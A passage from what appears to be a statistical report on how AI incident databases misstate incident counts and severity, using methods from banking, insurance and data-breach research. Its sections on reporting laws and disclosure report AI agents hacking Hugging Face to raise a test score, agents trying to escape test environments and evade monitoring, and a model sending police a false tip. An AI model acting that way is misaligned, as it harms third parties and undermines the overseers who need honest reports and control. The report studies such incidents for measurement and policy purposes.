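q = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx.

By Bayes' rule, the sizes of the recorded incidents have the density

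g(x) = p(x) f(x) / q.

If the deployer has n incidents, the number that become entries, M, follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability q. Adding up over all possible values of n gives the probability of a record with m entries of sizes x1 to xm:

[Σ P(N = n) × (n choose m) × q^m × (1 − q)^(n − m)] × g(x1) × ... × g(xm)

The part in square brackets contains only the count, and the rest contains only the sizes, so if counts and sizes were independent before a fixed filter, they are still independent after it. The filter does change both distributions. The recorded rate is q times the true rate, and the recorded sizes over-represent those more likely to pass the filter.

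Suppose 1,000 incidents occur, most of them small:

| Size | Incidents | Inclusion probability | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.9% | 59 |

The 59 entries have an average size of about 85, while the true average is 10.9. These entries contain 46% of the harm but 6% of the incidents. The recorded count is too low by a factor of 17, and the recorded average size is too high by a factor of 7.8. These errors partly cancel, so the recorded total harm is too low by a factor of only 2.2.

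The errors in the count and the average size no longer cancel if an analyst corrects only one of them. For example, an analyst who learned from another source that there were really 1,000 incidents, and multiplied that number by the average size in the database, would get a total of about 84,900 instead of the true 10,900.

The filter also hides differences in risk between deployers. Dionne and Dahen (2007) show in *What about Underevaluating Operational Value at Risk in the Banking Sector?* that if the true counts are negative binomial, the recorded counts are too, with the same shape parameter and a smaller mean. The amount by which the variance-to-mean ratio exceeds 1 is multiplied by q. If the true variance is three times the true mean and q is 5.9%, the recorded variance is only 1.12 times the recorded mean. An analyst could easily mistake such counts for Poisson and conclude that all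 deployers are equally risky.

### Why the entries cannot reveal the filter

If the true incident rate is λ, the database receives incidents of size x at a rate proportional to λ × p(x) × f(x). It contains no information about the three factors separately. Each of the following situations produces the same 59 expected entries, nine of size 1 and 50 of size 100:

| Inclusion probability, size 1 | Inclusion probability, size 100 | True incidents | True average size | True total harm |
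|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 59 | 85 | 5,009 |
| 10% | 10% | 590 | 85 | 50,090 |
| 1% | 50% | 1,000 | 10.9 | 10,900 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9,100 | 2.1 | 19,000 |

More entries would make the estimates of nine and 50 more precise but would not help us choose between the rows. Choosing requires an assumption about the shape of p(x) or f(x), or information from outside the database.

### When a fixed filter changes the dependence

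A fixed filter preserves independence, but it can reverse an existing dependence. In the earlier example of negative dependence, half of all deployers average one incident of size 10 a year and the other half average three of size 2. If half of the large incidents and a tenth of the small ones become entries, the first kind of deployer averages 0.5 entries a year and the second kind 0.3. The average recorded size is then 6.6 among deployers with one entry, 7.6 among those with two and 8.3 among those with three, so the dependence has become positive.

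The proof also assumes that the same p(x) applies to every deployer. Suppose deployers in two countries have the same number of incidents, and in both countries one incident in ten has size 100 and the rest have size 1. In one country, 10% of the small incidents and 50% of the large ones are recorded. In the other, which the English-language press rarely covers, none of the small incidents and 10% of the large ones are recorded. For every 100 incidents, the first country has 14 entries with an average size of 36, and the second has one entry of size 100. Count and size appear negatively dependent, although the deployers differ only in their press coverage.

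A test may reject independence among entries for several reasons, including differences between deployers in which incidents get recorded. Even if the dependence is real, it may appear in the entries with the wrong sign.

### Banks that record only losses above a threshold

Banks face a simpler version of this problem with operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Fraud by a trader is one example. Many banks record only losses above a threshold L, typically around €10,000 (Shevchenko, 2008, *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*). The probability p(x) that a loss of size x is recorded is therefore 0 below L and 1 above it.

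If F is the cumulative distribution of loss sizes, a share 1 − F(L) of losses exceeds the threshold. The recorded sizes then have the density f(x) / (1 − F(L)), and a Poisson rate λ becomes λ × (1 − F(L)). The likelihood of several years of records is

Π P(n_t; λ(1 − F(L))) × Π f(x_i) / (1 − F(L))

where the first product runs over years, with n_t recorded losses in year t, and the second over all recorded losses. With a constant threshold, the analyst can fit the sizes first and then divide the average recorded count by 1 − F(L) to estimate λ. Shevchenko warns that the method assumes that missing and recorded losses follow the same distribution, and advises extreme caution when a large share is missing.

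Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk*, calculated how much a bank understates its risk when it skips this correction. They assumed Poisson counts and lognormal sizes, and estimated the annual loss that a bank would exceed in only one year in a thousand, which regulators used to set capital. Fitting an ordinary lognormal to the recorded losses understated this figure by up to about 35% when sizes varied moderately and by more than 50% when they varied more. The bank leaves the small losses out of its count, and it underestimates the spread of sizes because the recorded losses exclude the low end.

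They also simulated four years of losses for a bank with 20 losses a year and removed the smallest 10%, which left 62 losses. They then fitted three models, including a "shifted" one that treats the threshold as the smallest possible loss:

| Model | One-in-a-thousand loss, best-fitting parameters | Same, allowing for uncertainty in the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects for the missing losses | 18,000 | 51,000 |
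| Shifted | 22,000 | 32,000 |
| Ignores the missing losses | 8,400 | 12,000 |

The parameters used in the simulation imply a true value of about 50,000. Even the correct model, with a known threshold and only a tenth of losses missing, gave about a third of that without an allowance for parameter uncertainty. With the allowance, the estimate was close to the true value, but this is partly luck because it comes from a single simulated sample.

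Dionne and Dahen measured the effect in real data from a Canadian bank, which had recorded 97 losses from employment disputes in three years. For these losses, the standard method understated the one-in-a-thousand annual loss by 27%. The error came partly from ignoring losses below the threshold and partly from assuming Poisson counts when the actual counts varied more. However, the correction relied on the bank directors' estimate of the share of losses below the threshold. For external fraud, where the bank had recorded every loss, 59% of the 22,178 events fell below the threshold.

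### How badly the missing share can be estimated

Knowing the threshold doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how many losses lie below it. Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2018), in *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, simulated 2,000 datasets and gave the estimator the correct threshold and the correct family of size distributions. Each dataset covered 14 years with an average of 100 losses a year, or about 1,400 losses before truncation, which is close to the number of entries in the AIID.

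| True share below the threshold | Average estimate from recorded losses only | Average estimate if the number of small losses is known | Datasets in which both methods converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 1,967 |
| 5% | 7.2% | 5% | 1,779 |
| 10% | 20.6% | 10% | 1,263 |
| 20% | 39.8% | 20% | 860 |

With a fifth of losses missing, the average estimate was twice the true share, and more than half of the datasets produced no usable comparison. The problem disappeared once the analyst knew how many losses fell below the threshold, even without knowing their sizes. Statisticians call data with a known number of missing losses censored rather than truncated. Hadley and colleagues therefore recommend that banks count their small losses even if they do not measure them.

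An AI developer could do the same by publishing the number of minor incidents it finds in its logs, which takes much less work than describing each one. Without such a count, these methods are unlikely to work well. Luo and colleagues consider it impractical to fit a distribution when more than 60% of the data are missing, and in the earlier example with 59 entries, 94% are missing.

Hadley and colleagues note that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, stopped letting banks use internal models of this kind to calculate capital for operational risk. The committee considered the models too complex and their results too variable.

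### Public losses and hidden thresholds

Banks also use commercial databases of losses at other companies, and these resemble AI incident databases much more closely. In *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003) studied two that drew on news reports, court filings and company filings. Both contained only losses above $1 million, but many such losses were missing. A bank might have kept quiet about a loss or settled it confidentially, the press might not have found it interesting, or the database's staff might have overlooked the article.

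De Fontnouvelle and colleagues gave each loss its own hidden threshold and assumed that the loss became public only if it exceeded that threshold. Let x be the natural logarithm of a loss in millions of dollars. They assumed that x has the density

f(x) = exp(−x/b) / b

so that losses in dollars follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 1/b. They also assumed that the hidden thresholds follow a logistic distribution, which makes the probability that a loss becomes public

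G(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − τ)/β)).

The probability that a loss of size x becomes public, G(x), rises with x along an S-shaped curve and reaches 50% at x = τ. G(x) is one choice of p(x), and the density of public losses is f(x) × G(x), rescaled to integrate to 1.

The two databases gave almost identical estimates, with b at about 0.65 and a 50% chance that a loss of $86 million would become public. Among public losses, 1% exceeded $300 million. After the correction, the estimated level exceeded by 1% of all losses above $1 million was only about $20 million.

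The paper also gives reporting probabilities of 80% for a $500 million loss and 10% for a $5 million loss, but these do not fit its data. They come from multiplying by β in the formula instead of dividing by it, and they imply a median public loss near $2 million, when the actual median was $6 million. Dividing by β, as above, gives probabilities of about 90% and 3% and closely reproduces the largest 5% and 1% of public losses. It also implies that only about one in 70 losses above $1 million became public.

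The model can separate reporting from size only because it assumes a shape for each. In effect, it estimates b from the largest losses, assuming that nearly all of them become public. It then extends the same Pareto distribution down to $1 million to estimate how many smaller losses are missing. If reporting kept rising with size throughout the data, or if small losses followed a different pattern from large ones, the estimate would be wrong even if the model fitted the data perfectly.

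De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that the sizes of public losses clearly differed between banks' lines of business, such as retail banking and trading. But the data were consistent both with a model in which only the losses differed and with one in which only the reporting differed. They also excluded losses outside the United States, which were about twice as large as American ones at each percentile they compared. Foreign losses may really be larger, or American databases may miss more of the small foreign losses.

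Small errors in b can also greatly change the estimated size of extreme losses. For a bank with 60 losses above $1 million a year, raising b from 0.55 to 0.75 increased the one-in-a-thousand annual loss from $600 million to $4 billion.

### Asking experts how much is missing

Guillen, Gustafsson and colleagues (2007), in *Using External Data in Operational Risk*, estimated the filter from expert opinion instead of assuming its shape. They asked eight senior risk managers at an international insurer how likely losses of various sizes and types were to become public, drew smooth curves through the answers, and used the curves to correct a commercial database of more than 10,000 losses.

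The correction varied widely by type of loss. Depending on the assumed size distribution, it raised the number of internal frauds from 1,247 to between 1,708 and 1,798, and the number of losses from failed transactions and processes from 75 to between 363 and 419. With lognormal sizes, the one-in-a-thousand annual loss for all types together rose from £56 billion to £102 billion.

Correction raised Guillen and colleagues' estimate but lowered de Fontnouvelle and colleagues' estimate, because the two studies treat the count differently. Guillen and colleagues corrected both the count and the sizes, and the additional losses outweighed the lower average size. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues took the count from what banks told them about their own losses, so correcting the public data could only lower their estimate. In the example with 59 entries, correcting both count and size raises the total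 from 5,009 to 10,900, while correcting only the size, after the true count is known, lowers it from 84,900 to 10,900.

Estimates of how much is missing also differ widely between the studies. The risk managers' answers imply that about 60% of losses were public, while the model by de Fontnouvelle and colleagues implies about 1.4%. The databases cover different industries and countries, but that can hardly explain a more than 40-fold difference. Guillen and colleagues concede that very little is known about the extent of under-reporting, and even less about whether experts can estimate it.

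### Options without a known threshold

AI incident databases have no known threshold like a bank's. New laws set some, but Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law on frontier AI covers only the most serious events at a few developers and does not require reports to be public. The banking methods therefore need something to replace the threshold:

| Method | What it needs instead of a known threshold | Main difficulty with AI incidents |
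|---|---|---|
| Use only very large incidents | A size above which nearly every incident becomes an entry | Few incidents are left, and some large harms are too diffuse to be noticed |
| Count small incidents | A total from developers' logs or another outside source | Developers rarely publish one |
| Model hidden thresholds | Numerical sizes and assumed shapes for p(x) and f(x) | Most entries have no numerical size, and the data cannot confirm the shapes |
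| Ask experts | Estimates of p(x) for each size and kind of harm | Nobody has shown that such estimates are accurate |

Using only very large incidents is the most promising option where harm is visible and easy to attribute, as with deaths in driverless car crashes. An analyst can then choose a threshold and apply the truncated likelihood above it. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues tested their model in a similar way by raising the minimum loss from $1 million to as much as $10 million, and b did not change significantly. This supports the Pareto shape, but the estimates could also stay stable if reporting rose steadily with loss size.

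Hidden-threshold models are a poor fit for most AI harms because they assume that larger losses are more likely to become public. That assumption suits banks, whose largest losses usually involve a lawsuit, a regulator or a disclosure to shareholders. But the largest AI harms may consist of many small harms, like those of the credit-scoring model, that no single person has reason to report.

An analyst can compare years without knowing the filter if p(x) and the distribution of sizes both stay the same. In that case, q cancels out of the ratio between two years, and twice as many entries means that the expected number of incidents has doubled. Mengesha and colleagues make the same argument for preferring trends to absolute numbers. If sizes change, though, the number of entries can change even when the number of incidents does not. In the example with 1,000 incidents, if large incidents rose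 from 100 to 200 and small ones fell from 900 to 800, the number of entries would rise from 59 to 108.

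## When the chance of being recorded changes over time

Comparisons between years are unreliable if the chance of an incident being recorded changes over time. The database can then show a trend, or a relationship between count and size, that does not exist among the actual incidents.

Suppose 900 incidents of size 1 and 100 of size 100 occur every month, and only the inclusion probabilities change:

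| Filter | Inclusion probability, size 1 | Inclusion probability, size 100 | Entries | Average recorded size | Recorded total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1% | 50% | 59 | 85 | 5,009 |
| Wider coverage of small incidents | 5% | 60% | 105 | 58 | 6,045 |
| Full coverage of large incidents | 1% | 100% | 109 | 92 | 10,009 |

The true figures stay at 1,000 incidents a month with an average size of 10.9. If the database starts to record more small incidents, the number of entries rises by 78% and their average size falls by 32%. An analyst would find negative dependence between count and size, and might conclude that incidents had become more frequent but milder. If the database instead starts to record every large incident, count and average size both rise, which is positive dependence, and recorded harm doubles.

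The average recorded size in this example depends only on the ratio between the two inclusion probabilities. If both double, to 2% and 100%, the number of entries doubles to 118 but the average stays at 85, so count and size remain unrelated. However, changes in the inclusion probabilities can make the monthly count look erratic even when incidents occur at a stable rate. If half of all months average 59 entries and half average 118, the variance of the monthly count is about 11 times its mean, even if the count in each month is Poisson.

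An analyst who knows when the filter changed can fit the model to each period separately, but can't tell from the entries alone when it changed, or even whether it did. Under the initial filter, the database would also receive 109 entries averaging 92 if the actual number of large incidents rose from 100 to 200 a month. It would receive 105 entries averaging 58 if small incidents rose from 900 to 4,500 and large ones from 100 to 120. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs outside evidence about what people report and why.

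### Public attention

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two ways that attention could bias the AI Incident Database (AIID). When AI gets more attention, people report more incidents, so entries increase along with the use of AI. But as AI becomes routine, individual failures are less newsworthy, and a growing share may go unreported. Its researchers suspect that the second effect is far stronger.

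Both effects probably apply mainly to small incidents. A fatal crash makes the news in any year, but an embarrassing chatbot reply may do so only while chatbots are a novelty. Rising attention would then increase the number of entries and lower their average size. Fading attention would do the reverse, so either change would create negative dependence between count and average size.

A falling inclusion probability can also look like an improvement in safety. The same researchers combined the AIID with lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents. From 2023 to 2025 this index grew 3.8-fold while an index of AI use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They take this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable. However, an 80% fall in the share of incidents that are recorded would give the same result without any improvement, and they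 suspect that this share has fallen for the AIID.

Without the AIID, the ratio still falls by 69%, but the chance of being recorded changes over time in the other sources too. Companies that spend more on detection find more violations. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared chats discoverable and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. The researchers excluded them because one product decision would otherwise have looked like a surge in incidents.

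An analyst can try to measure attention and adjust for it. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" to help explain the monthly number of deepfake incidents in the AIID. The estimated effect was large, with a rate ratio of 1.88, but the data were also consistent with no effect (p = 0.12). Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because people also search for deepfakes more when deepfakes do more harm, so the adjustment could remove part of a real increase.

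Attention and incidents can move in opposite directions. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, and its collisions fell to almost zero. Abraham and colleagues found slightly more autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID from the six months after the suspension than from the six months before it. They attribute the rise to a surge in media coverage, but the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

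The database can also affect how much attention incidents get. In early 2026 an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a story on deepfake fraud that described the post as a study. Coverage like this may well lead readers to notice and submit more cases.

### Incentives to stay silent

Many car insurers give a discount for years without a claim. A driver therefore has reason to pay for a repair instead of claiming when the repair costs less than the future discounts they would lose, which actuaries call bonus hunger.

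Suppose two drivers each average one loss a year, equally likely to be $500 or $3,000. The first would lose $1,000 in future discounts by making a claim, and so claims only the $3,000 losses, averaging 0.5 claims a year. The second would lose only $300, and so claims every loss, averaging one claim a year with a mean size of $1,750. In the insurer's records, the driver with more claims has smaller ones on average, although both drivers' losses follow the same pattern. The smallest loss worth claiming can also change over time for a single driver, because each claim and each claim-free year changes the discount at stake.

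Park and colleagues' model of bonus hunger accounts for two findings that had seemed contradictory: weak positive dependence for liability claims and moderately negative dependence for collision claims. It also implies that the strength of the dependence differs between discount classes, so using a single parameter for all drivers may be wrong.

Companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to disclose an AI incident. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's securities filings from the 12 months after the incident. Only four incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings, and another three appeared only through a related legal consequence. For 278 of the others, the filings discussed AI risk in general terms, but that language matched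 both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases.

The seven disclosures mostly concerned incidents with large financial effects or formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. The severity of the harm seemed to matter less. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents (5%) and five of the other 265 (2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

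Disclosure was also less common at companies with many incidents. The five companies with the most incidents disclosed three of their 254 incidents (1%), while the other 16 disclosed four of 53 (8%), possibly because a loss that matters to investors in a small company may be trivial for Alphabet or Microsoft. Seven disclosures are too few to be sure, but in a database built from company filings, an incident's chance of being included could depend on how many incidents the company has had.

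The study starts from incidents that were already public, so it cannot show how many incidents neither the AIID nor investors know about. It does provide a baseline for disclosure before new reporting laws take effect. If disclosure rises afterward, the new duty to report could explain the change as easily as a rise in harm.

### New reporting laws

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, sets a much higher threshold for developers of the most advanced models. It mainly covers deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make catastrophe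 materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act also targets the most serious events, but gives developers 72 hours to report them, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also enacted a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

An event can therefore be reportable in one place but not another. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe incident the company had seen. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified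 the EU authorities. A count based on EU notifications would include this incident even though a count based on California's mandatory reports would miss it.

The thresholds may change in response to the breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI originally opposed the law. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such reforms would add many minor events, so the count would rise and the average size would fall. Stricter enforcement of the duty to report deaths would raise the average by adding large incidents.

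Federal policy changed within weeks. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer. Federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that also covers near misses, events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. In it, the agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did, which could reveal more incidents even if agents behaved no worse.

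Companies had begun to disclose more even before the White House acted. In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, Axios reported on tens of thousands of agent incidents, many of which were still not public, according to Mills. The incidents included successful and unsuccessful attempts to escape test environments and avoid monitoring, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

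That total depends partly on how much the companies test. In experiments that could be completed only by escaping a secure environment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 670,000 such runs would produce about 10,000 attempts, and doubling the runs would double the attempts without any change in the model.

If even a small share of these cases were released, they could outnumber a public database's other new entries. If there were 20,000 and the AIID accepted 1% of them, it would gain 200 entries, more than the 148 incident numbers it added from May to July 2026. Most would involve little or no known harm, so the count would rise and the average size would fall sharply, even if AI systems behaved as before.

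### How data-breach laws blurred the trend

US states adopted data breach reporting laws at different times. Every state now requires companies to notify people whose data they have exposed, but California passed its law in 2002, while Alabama and South Dakota passed theirs in 2018. Many states later required companies to notify the state's attorney general as well. That requirement took effect in California in January 2012 and in Washington in July 2015.

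Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, argue that these changes help explain why studies of breach trends contradict each other. Most studies use databases that combine news stories, company websites and official notices. A new reporting law in one state adds cases to such a database even if the number of breaches stays the same. In Australia, notifications rose by 712% in the first year after reporting became mandatory.

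The laws also set different thresholds. Indiana requires companies to report every breach that affects a resident, while Washington requires reports only when a breach affects more than 500 residents. As a result, 7% of the breaches that Indiana publishes affect more than 500 residents, compared with 90% of Washington's. The order in which a national database added the two states would therefore determine the sign of the dependence between count and average size. Both would rise if Washington joined after Indiana, but the average would fall as the count rose if Indiana joined second.

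Avanzi and colleagues avoid this problem by using official notices from eight states and analyzing each state separately. They compare only breaches in the same size band, such as those affecting fewer than 250 residents, and leave out any that occurred before notification became mandatory. They also check when the published data begin. North Dakota has required notification since April 2015, but its database contains no reports from before January 2019.

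They found that the number of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and then rose in every state. This conclusion still depends on the assumption that the ratio of reported breaches to actual ones, which they call the reporting propensity, stayed roughly constant within each state. Heavier penalties could raise that ratio even if the law's threshold did not change. For AI incidents, the same approach would mean analyzing each source and legal regime separately instead of pooling them.

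### Models with a known, changing threshold

When the analyst knows how the threshold has changed, the banking models for truncated losses need only a small extension. Shevchenko and Temnov (2009) present it in *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold*, assuming that loss counts are Poisson and independent of loss sizes. Banks often need this extension even when their rules stay the same, because adjusting old losses for inflation also raises the threshold that applied to them. At 3% annual inflation, a €10,000 threshold from ten years ago is worth about €13,400 in today's money.

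As in the model with a constant threshold, λ is the true annual rate of losses, and F and f are the distribution and density of their sizes. With a threshold of L_m in year m, the bank records λ × (1 − F(L_m)) losses that year on average. For J recorded losses with sizes x1 to xJ, the likelihood is proportional to

λ^J × exp(−λ Σ [1 − F(L_m)]) × f(x1) × ... × f(xJ)

where the sum runs over years. Once the analyst has estimated F, the best estimate of the rate is

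λ = J / Σ [1 − F(L_m)].

The denominator works like exposure. A year in which the bank records half of its losses counts as half a year of observation.

Suppose a bank has 100 losses a year, with exponentially distributed sizes averaging $10,000. It records losses above $7,000 for two years, then raises the threshold to $23,000 for two more. About 50% of losses exceed the lower threshold and 10% exceed the higher one, so the expected yearly counts are roughly 50, 50, 10 and 10. The average recorded loss rises from $17,000 to $33,000. The formula gives the true rate, 120 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 100. An analyst who ignored the new threshold would conclude that losses had become 80% rarer and nearly twice as large.

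If the underlying losses stay the same, changing a sharp threshold can create only negative dependence between count and average size. Raising the threshold removes the smallest recorded losses, so the count falls and the average rises. Positive dependence, as in the example with full coverage of large incidents, requires large incidents to become more likely to be recorded relative to small ones while the total count also rises.

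A simpler method is to apply the highest threshold to every year. Counting only losses above $23,000 gives about ten in each of the four years and correctly shows no trend, but it discards 80 of the 120 losses. For AI incidents, the method works only if the chance of recording incidents above the chosen size has stayed constant.

The extended model does not solve the problem of an unknown threshold. Shevchenko and Temnov tested their method only on simulated data, and they warn that a change in an unknown threshold may be hard to distinguish from a change in the rate of losses. They do not address that case and doubt that it matters much in practice. They may be right about banks, which can look up their own reporting policies, but not about AI incident databases.

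### Reporting delay

Some incidents are missing from a database only because nobody has reported them yet. In July 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Any count of July's incidents made before then would have left it out.

Insurers call such cases "incurred but not reported" and estimate their number from past delays. They arrange claims in a run-off triangle, with a row for each period in which losses occurred and a column for each length of delay. In the following example, the number of incidents grows from 100 to 150 a quarter, and the latest data are from the end of the third quarter:

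| Quarter of occurrence | Reported in the same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Known so far | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 72 | 36 | not yet known | 108 | 120 |
| Third | 90 | not yet known | not yet known | 90 | 150 |

The known count is lower for the third quarter than for the second, but the third quarter's late reports have not yet arrived. The standard correction, the chain ladder, estimates how much the newer rows will grow from how much the older ones did. For incidents in the first two quarters, reports that arrived one quarter late raised the combined count from 132 to 198, a factor of 1.5. For incidents in the first quarter, reports that arrived two quarters late raised the count from 90 to 100, a factor of about 1.11. The estimate for the third quarter is 90 × 1.5 × 1.11, or about 150.

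Avanzi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The number of reported breaches appeared to fall after 2020, but it rose once they added their estimates of breaches not yet reported.

The chain ladder assumes that reporting delays follow the same pattern in every period. If the share of incidents reported in the quarter they occurred dropped from 60% to 45%, only about 68 of the third quarter's incidents would be known, and the estimate would be 113 instead of 150. Avanzi and colleagues found that reporting delays for breaches were getting longer, so their model lets the pattern change over time.

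It also allows for unusual reporting periods. This would be useful for the AIID, where an editor's search through old coverage, like the one for Kosovo, adds incidents from many earlier months at once. A chain ladder could treat such a burst as normal late reporting and project similar additions in future. Even a perfect correction for reporting delay leaves out incidents that never become entries.

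Reporting delays in the AIID differ greatly between types of incident. Abraham and colleagues found that the mean time from an incident to its reports was 170 days for autonomous vehicles, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Comparing a mean with a median exaggerates the difference, because a few very long delays raise a mean much more than a median. In the distribution they fitted to the autonomous-vehicle delays, the median is about 17 days, and about 59% of reports arrive within a month and 88% within a year.

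A count of last month's incidents would therefore include nearly all those involving deepfakes but omit many involving autonomous vehicles. Deepfakes would make up too large a share of recent entries, and because the two types cause different kinds of harm, the average incident size would be wrong too.

The choice of date can reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues found a downward trend in autonomous-vehicle incidents when they counted by report date, but an upward one when they counted by incident date, with the expected number rising by about 44% every three years. Neither trend accounts for the growth in miles driven.

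### When delay depends on size

If large and small incidents take different amounts of time to reach the database, recent months have the wrong average size as well as too few entries. Take the month that eventually has 105 entries, 45 of size 1 and 60 of size 100:

| Share of eventual entries recorded so far | Entries so far | Average recorded size |
|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 58 |
| 90% of small, 50% of large | about 71 | 43 |
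| 50% of small, 90% of large | about 77 | 71 |

When large incidents take longer to be recorded, recent months have fewer and smaller entries than older ones, which creates positive dependence between the number of entries and their size. When small incidents take longer, recent months have fewer but larger entries, and the dependence is negative.

As with a fixed filter, correcting only the count is not enough. Scaling the 71 entries up to 105 but keeping the average of 43 gives a total of about 4,500, a quarter below the correct 6,045.

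Companies take longer to report large data breaches. Avanzi and colleagues found that within a year, they had reported about 80% of breaches affecting more than 500 residents of a state, compared with 90% of those affecting fewer than 250. AI incidents probably show no consistent link between size and delay. A fatal robotaxi crash can make the news the same day, while a biased credit-scoring model can harm many people for years before anyone notices.

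The delay model used by Abraham and colleagues assumes that delay does not depend on severity. An analyst could instead build a separate run-off triangle for each size band, as in the study of data breaches, but this requires many incidents. Avanzi and colleagues put little weight on groups averaging fewer than five reports per cell. The AIID had only 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and just three of them were rated more than minor on the severity scale that Abraham and colleagues used. With so few cases, an analyst can do little more than leave out the most recent year, and the last month kept would still be missing about 12% of its autonomous-vehicle reports.

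## Shared causes and very large losses

Even a complete and prompt record of past incidents could be a poor guide to future harm. The insurance models described so far assume that deployers have incidents independently of each other, and that past incidents show how large the rare, extreme ones can be. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because many deployers use the same few AI models and the worst failures may not have happened yet.

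### When one model fails at many deployers

Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 10. If failures are independent, the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, so the standard deviation is about 3.

Now suppose that half of each deployer's risk comes from a model they all use. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that the model fails and causes all 1,000 deployers to fail. In other years they fail independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall annual chance of failure at 1%. The expected number of failures is still 10, but a shared failure puts the count 990 above that, which contributes about 0.005 × 990² = 4,900 to the variance. The other years contribute about 30, so the standard deviation is about 70.

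| Source of the risk | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of 200 or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | 3 | Practically zero |
| Half from one shared model | 10 | 70 | 0.5% |
| Half from five models, each with 200 deployers | 10 | 31 | 2.5% |

Adding deployers reduces the standard deviation relative to the expected number only when failures are independent. With 10,000 independent deployers, it falls from 32% of the expected number to 10%. If all the deployers share one model, it stays at about seven times the expected number, however many there are. Spreading them over five models that fail independently reduces it, but shared failures then happen five times as often.

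Past data would probably not reveal the problem. The chance that ten years pass without a shared failure is 95%. In such a decade, the deployers would average about five failures a year, varying no more than independent failures would. An analyst would conclude that failures were independent and would estimate their frequency at half its true value.

A copula between one deployer's claim count and claim sizes cannot represent this risk. Each deployer has a 1% chance of failure in every row of the table, and if every failure costs the same, size never depends on count. An analyst would therefore fit the same count model, size model and copula in all three cases. Sun and colleagues found positive dependence between the number and severity of a company's hacking breaches, but this does not show whether several companies suffer breaches together.

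The missing part is the covariance between deployers. If Si is the total loss of deployer i, then

Var(S1 + ... + S1000) = Σ Var(Si) + Σ Cov(Si, Sj)

where the second sum runs over all 999,000 ordered pairs of different deployers. In the example with one shared model, the correlation between any two deployers' failures is about 0.5. A correlation of just 0.01 would raise the standard deviation of the count from 3 to about 10, yet it would be almost impossible to detect by comparing two deployers.

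A shared failure can also link the sizes of losses. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) models an outage at a cloud provider that lasts the same time for every customer. Each customer loses a fixed amount per day until its backup starts, a smaller amount until the service returns, and a declining amount while it recovers. Suppose a customer loses $10,000 a day in a four-day outage, a backup halves the loss after one day, and recovery takes two more days. The customer loses $10,000 on the first day, $15,000 over the next three, and $5,000 during recovery, for a total of $30,000, compared with $50,000 without a backup. A longer outage raises every customer's loss at once, so averaging over many customers does not remove the uncertainty about the outage's length.

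### Idiosyncratic, systematic and systemic risk

Awiszus and colleagues divide cyber insurance risks into three types according to how they connect companies. The AI examples in this table extend their scheme.

| Type | Cause | Possible AI example | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiosyncratic | A problem at one company, independent of others | A hospital gives its chatbot the wrong instructions | The usual collective risk model |
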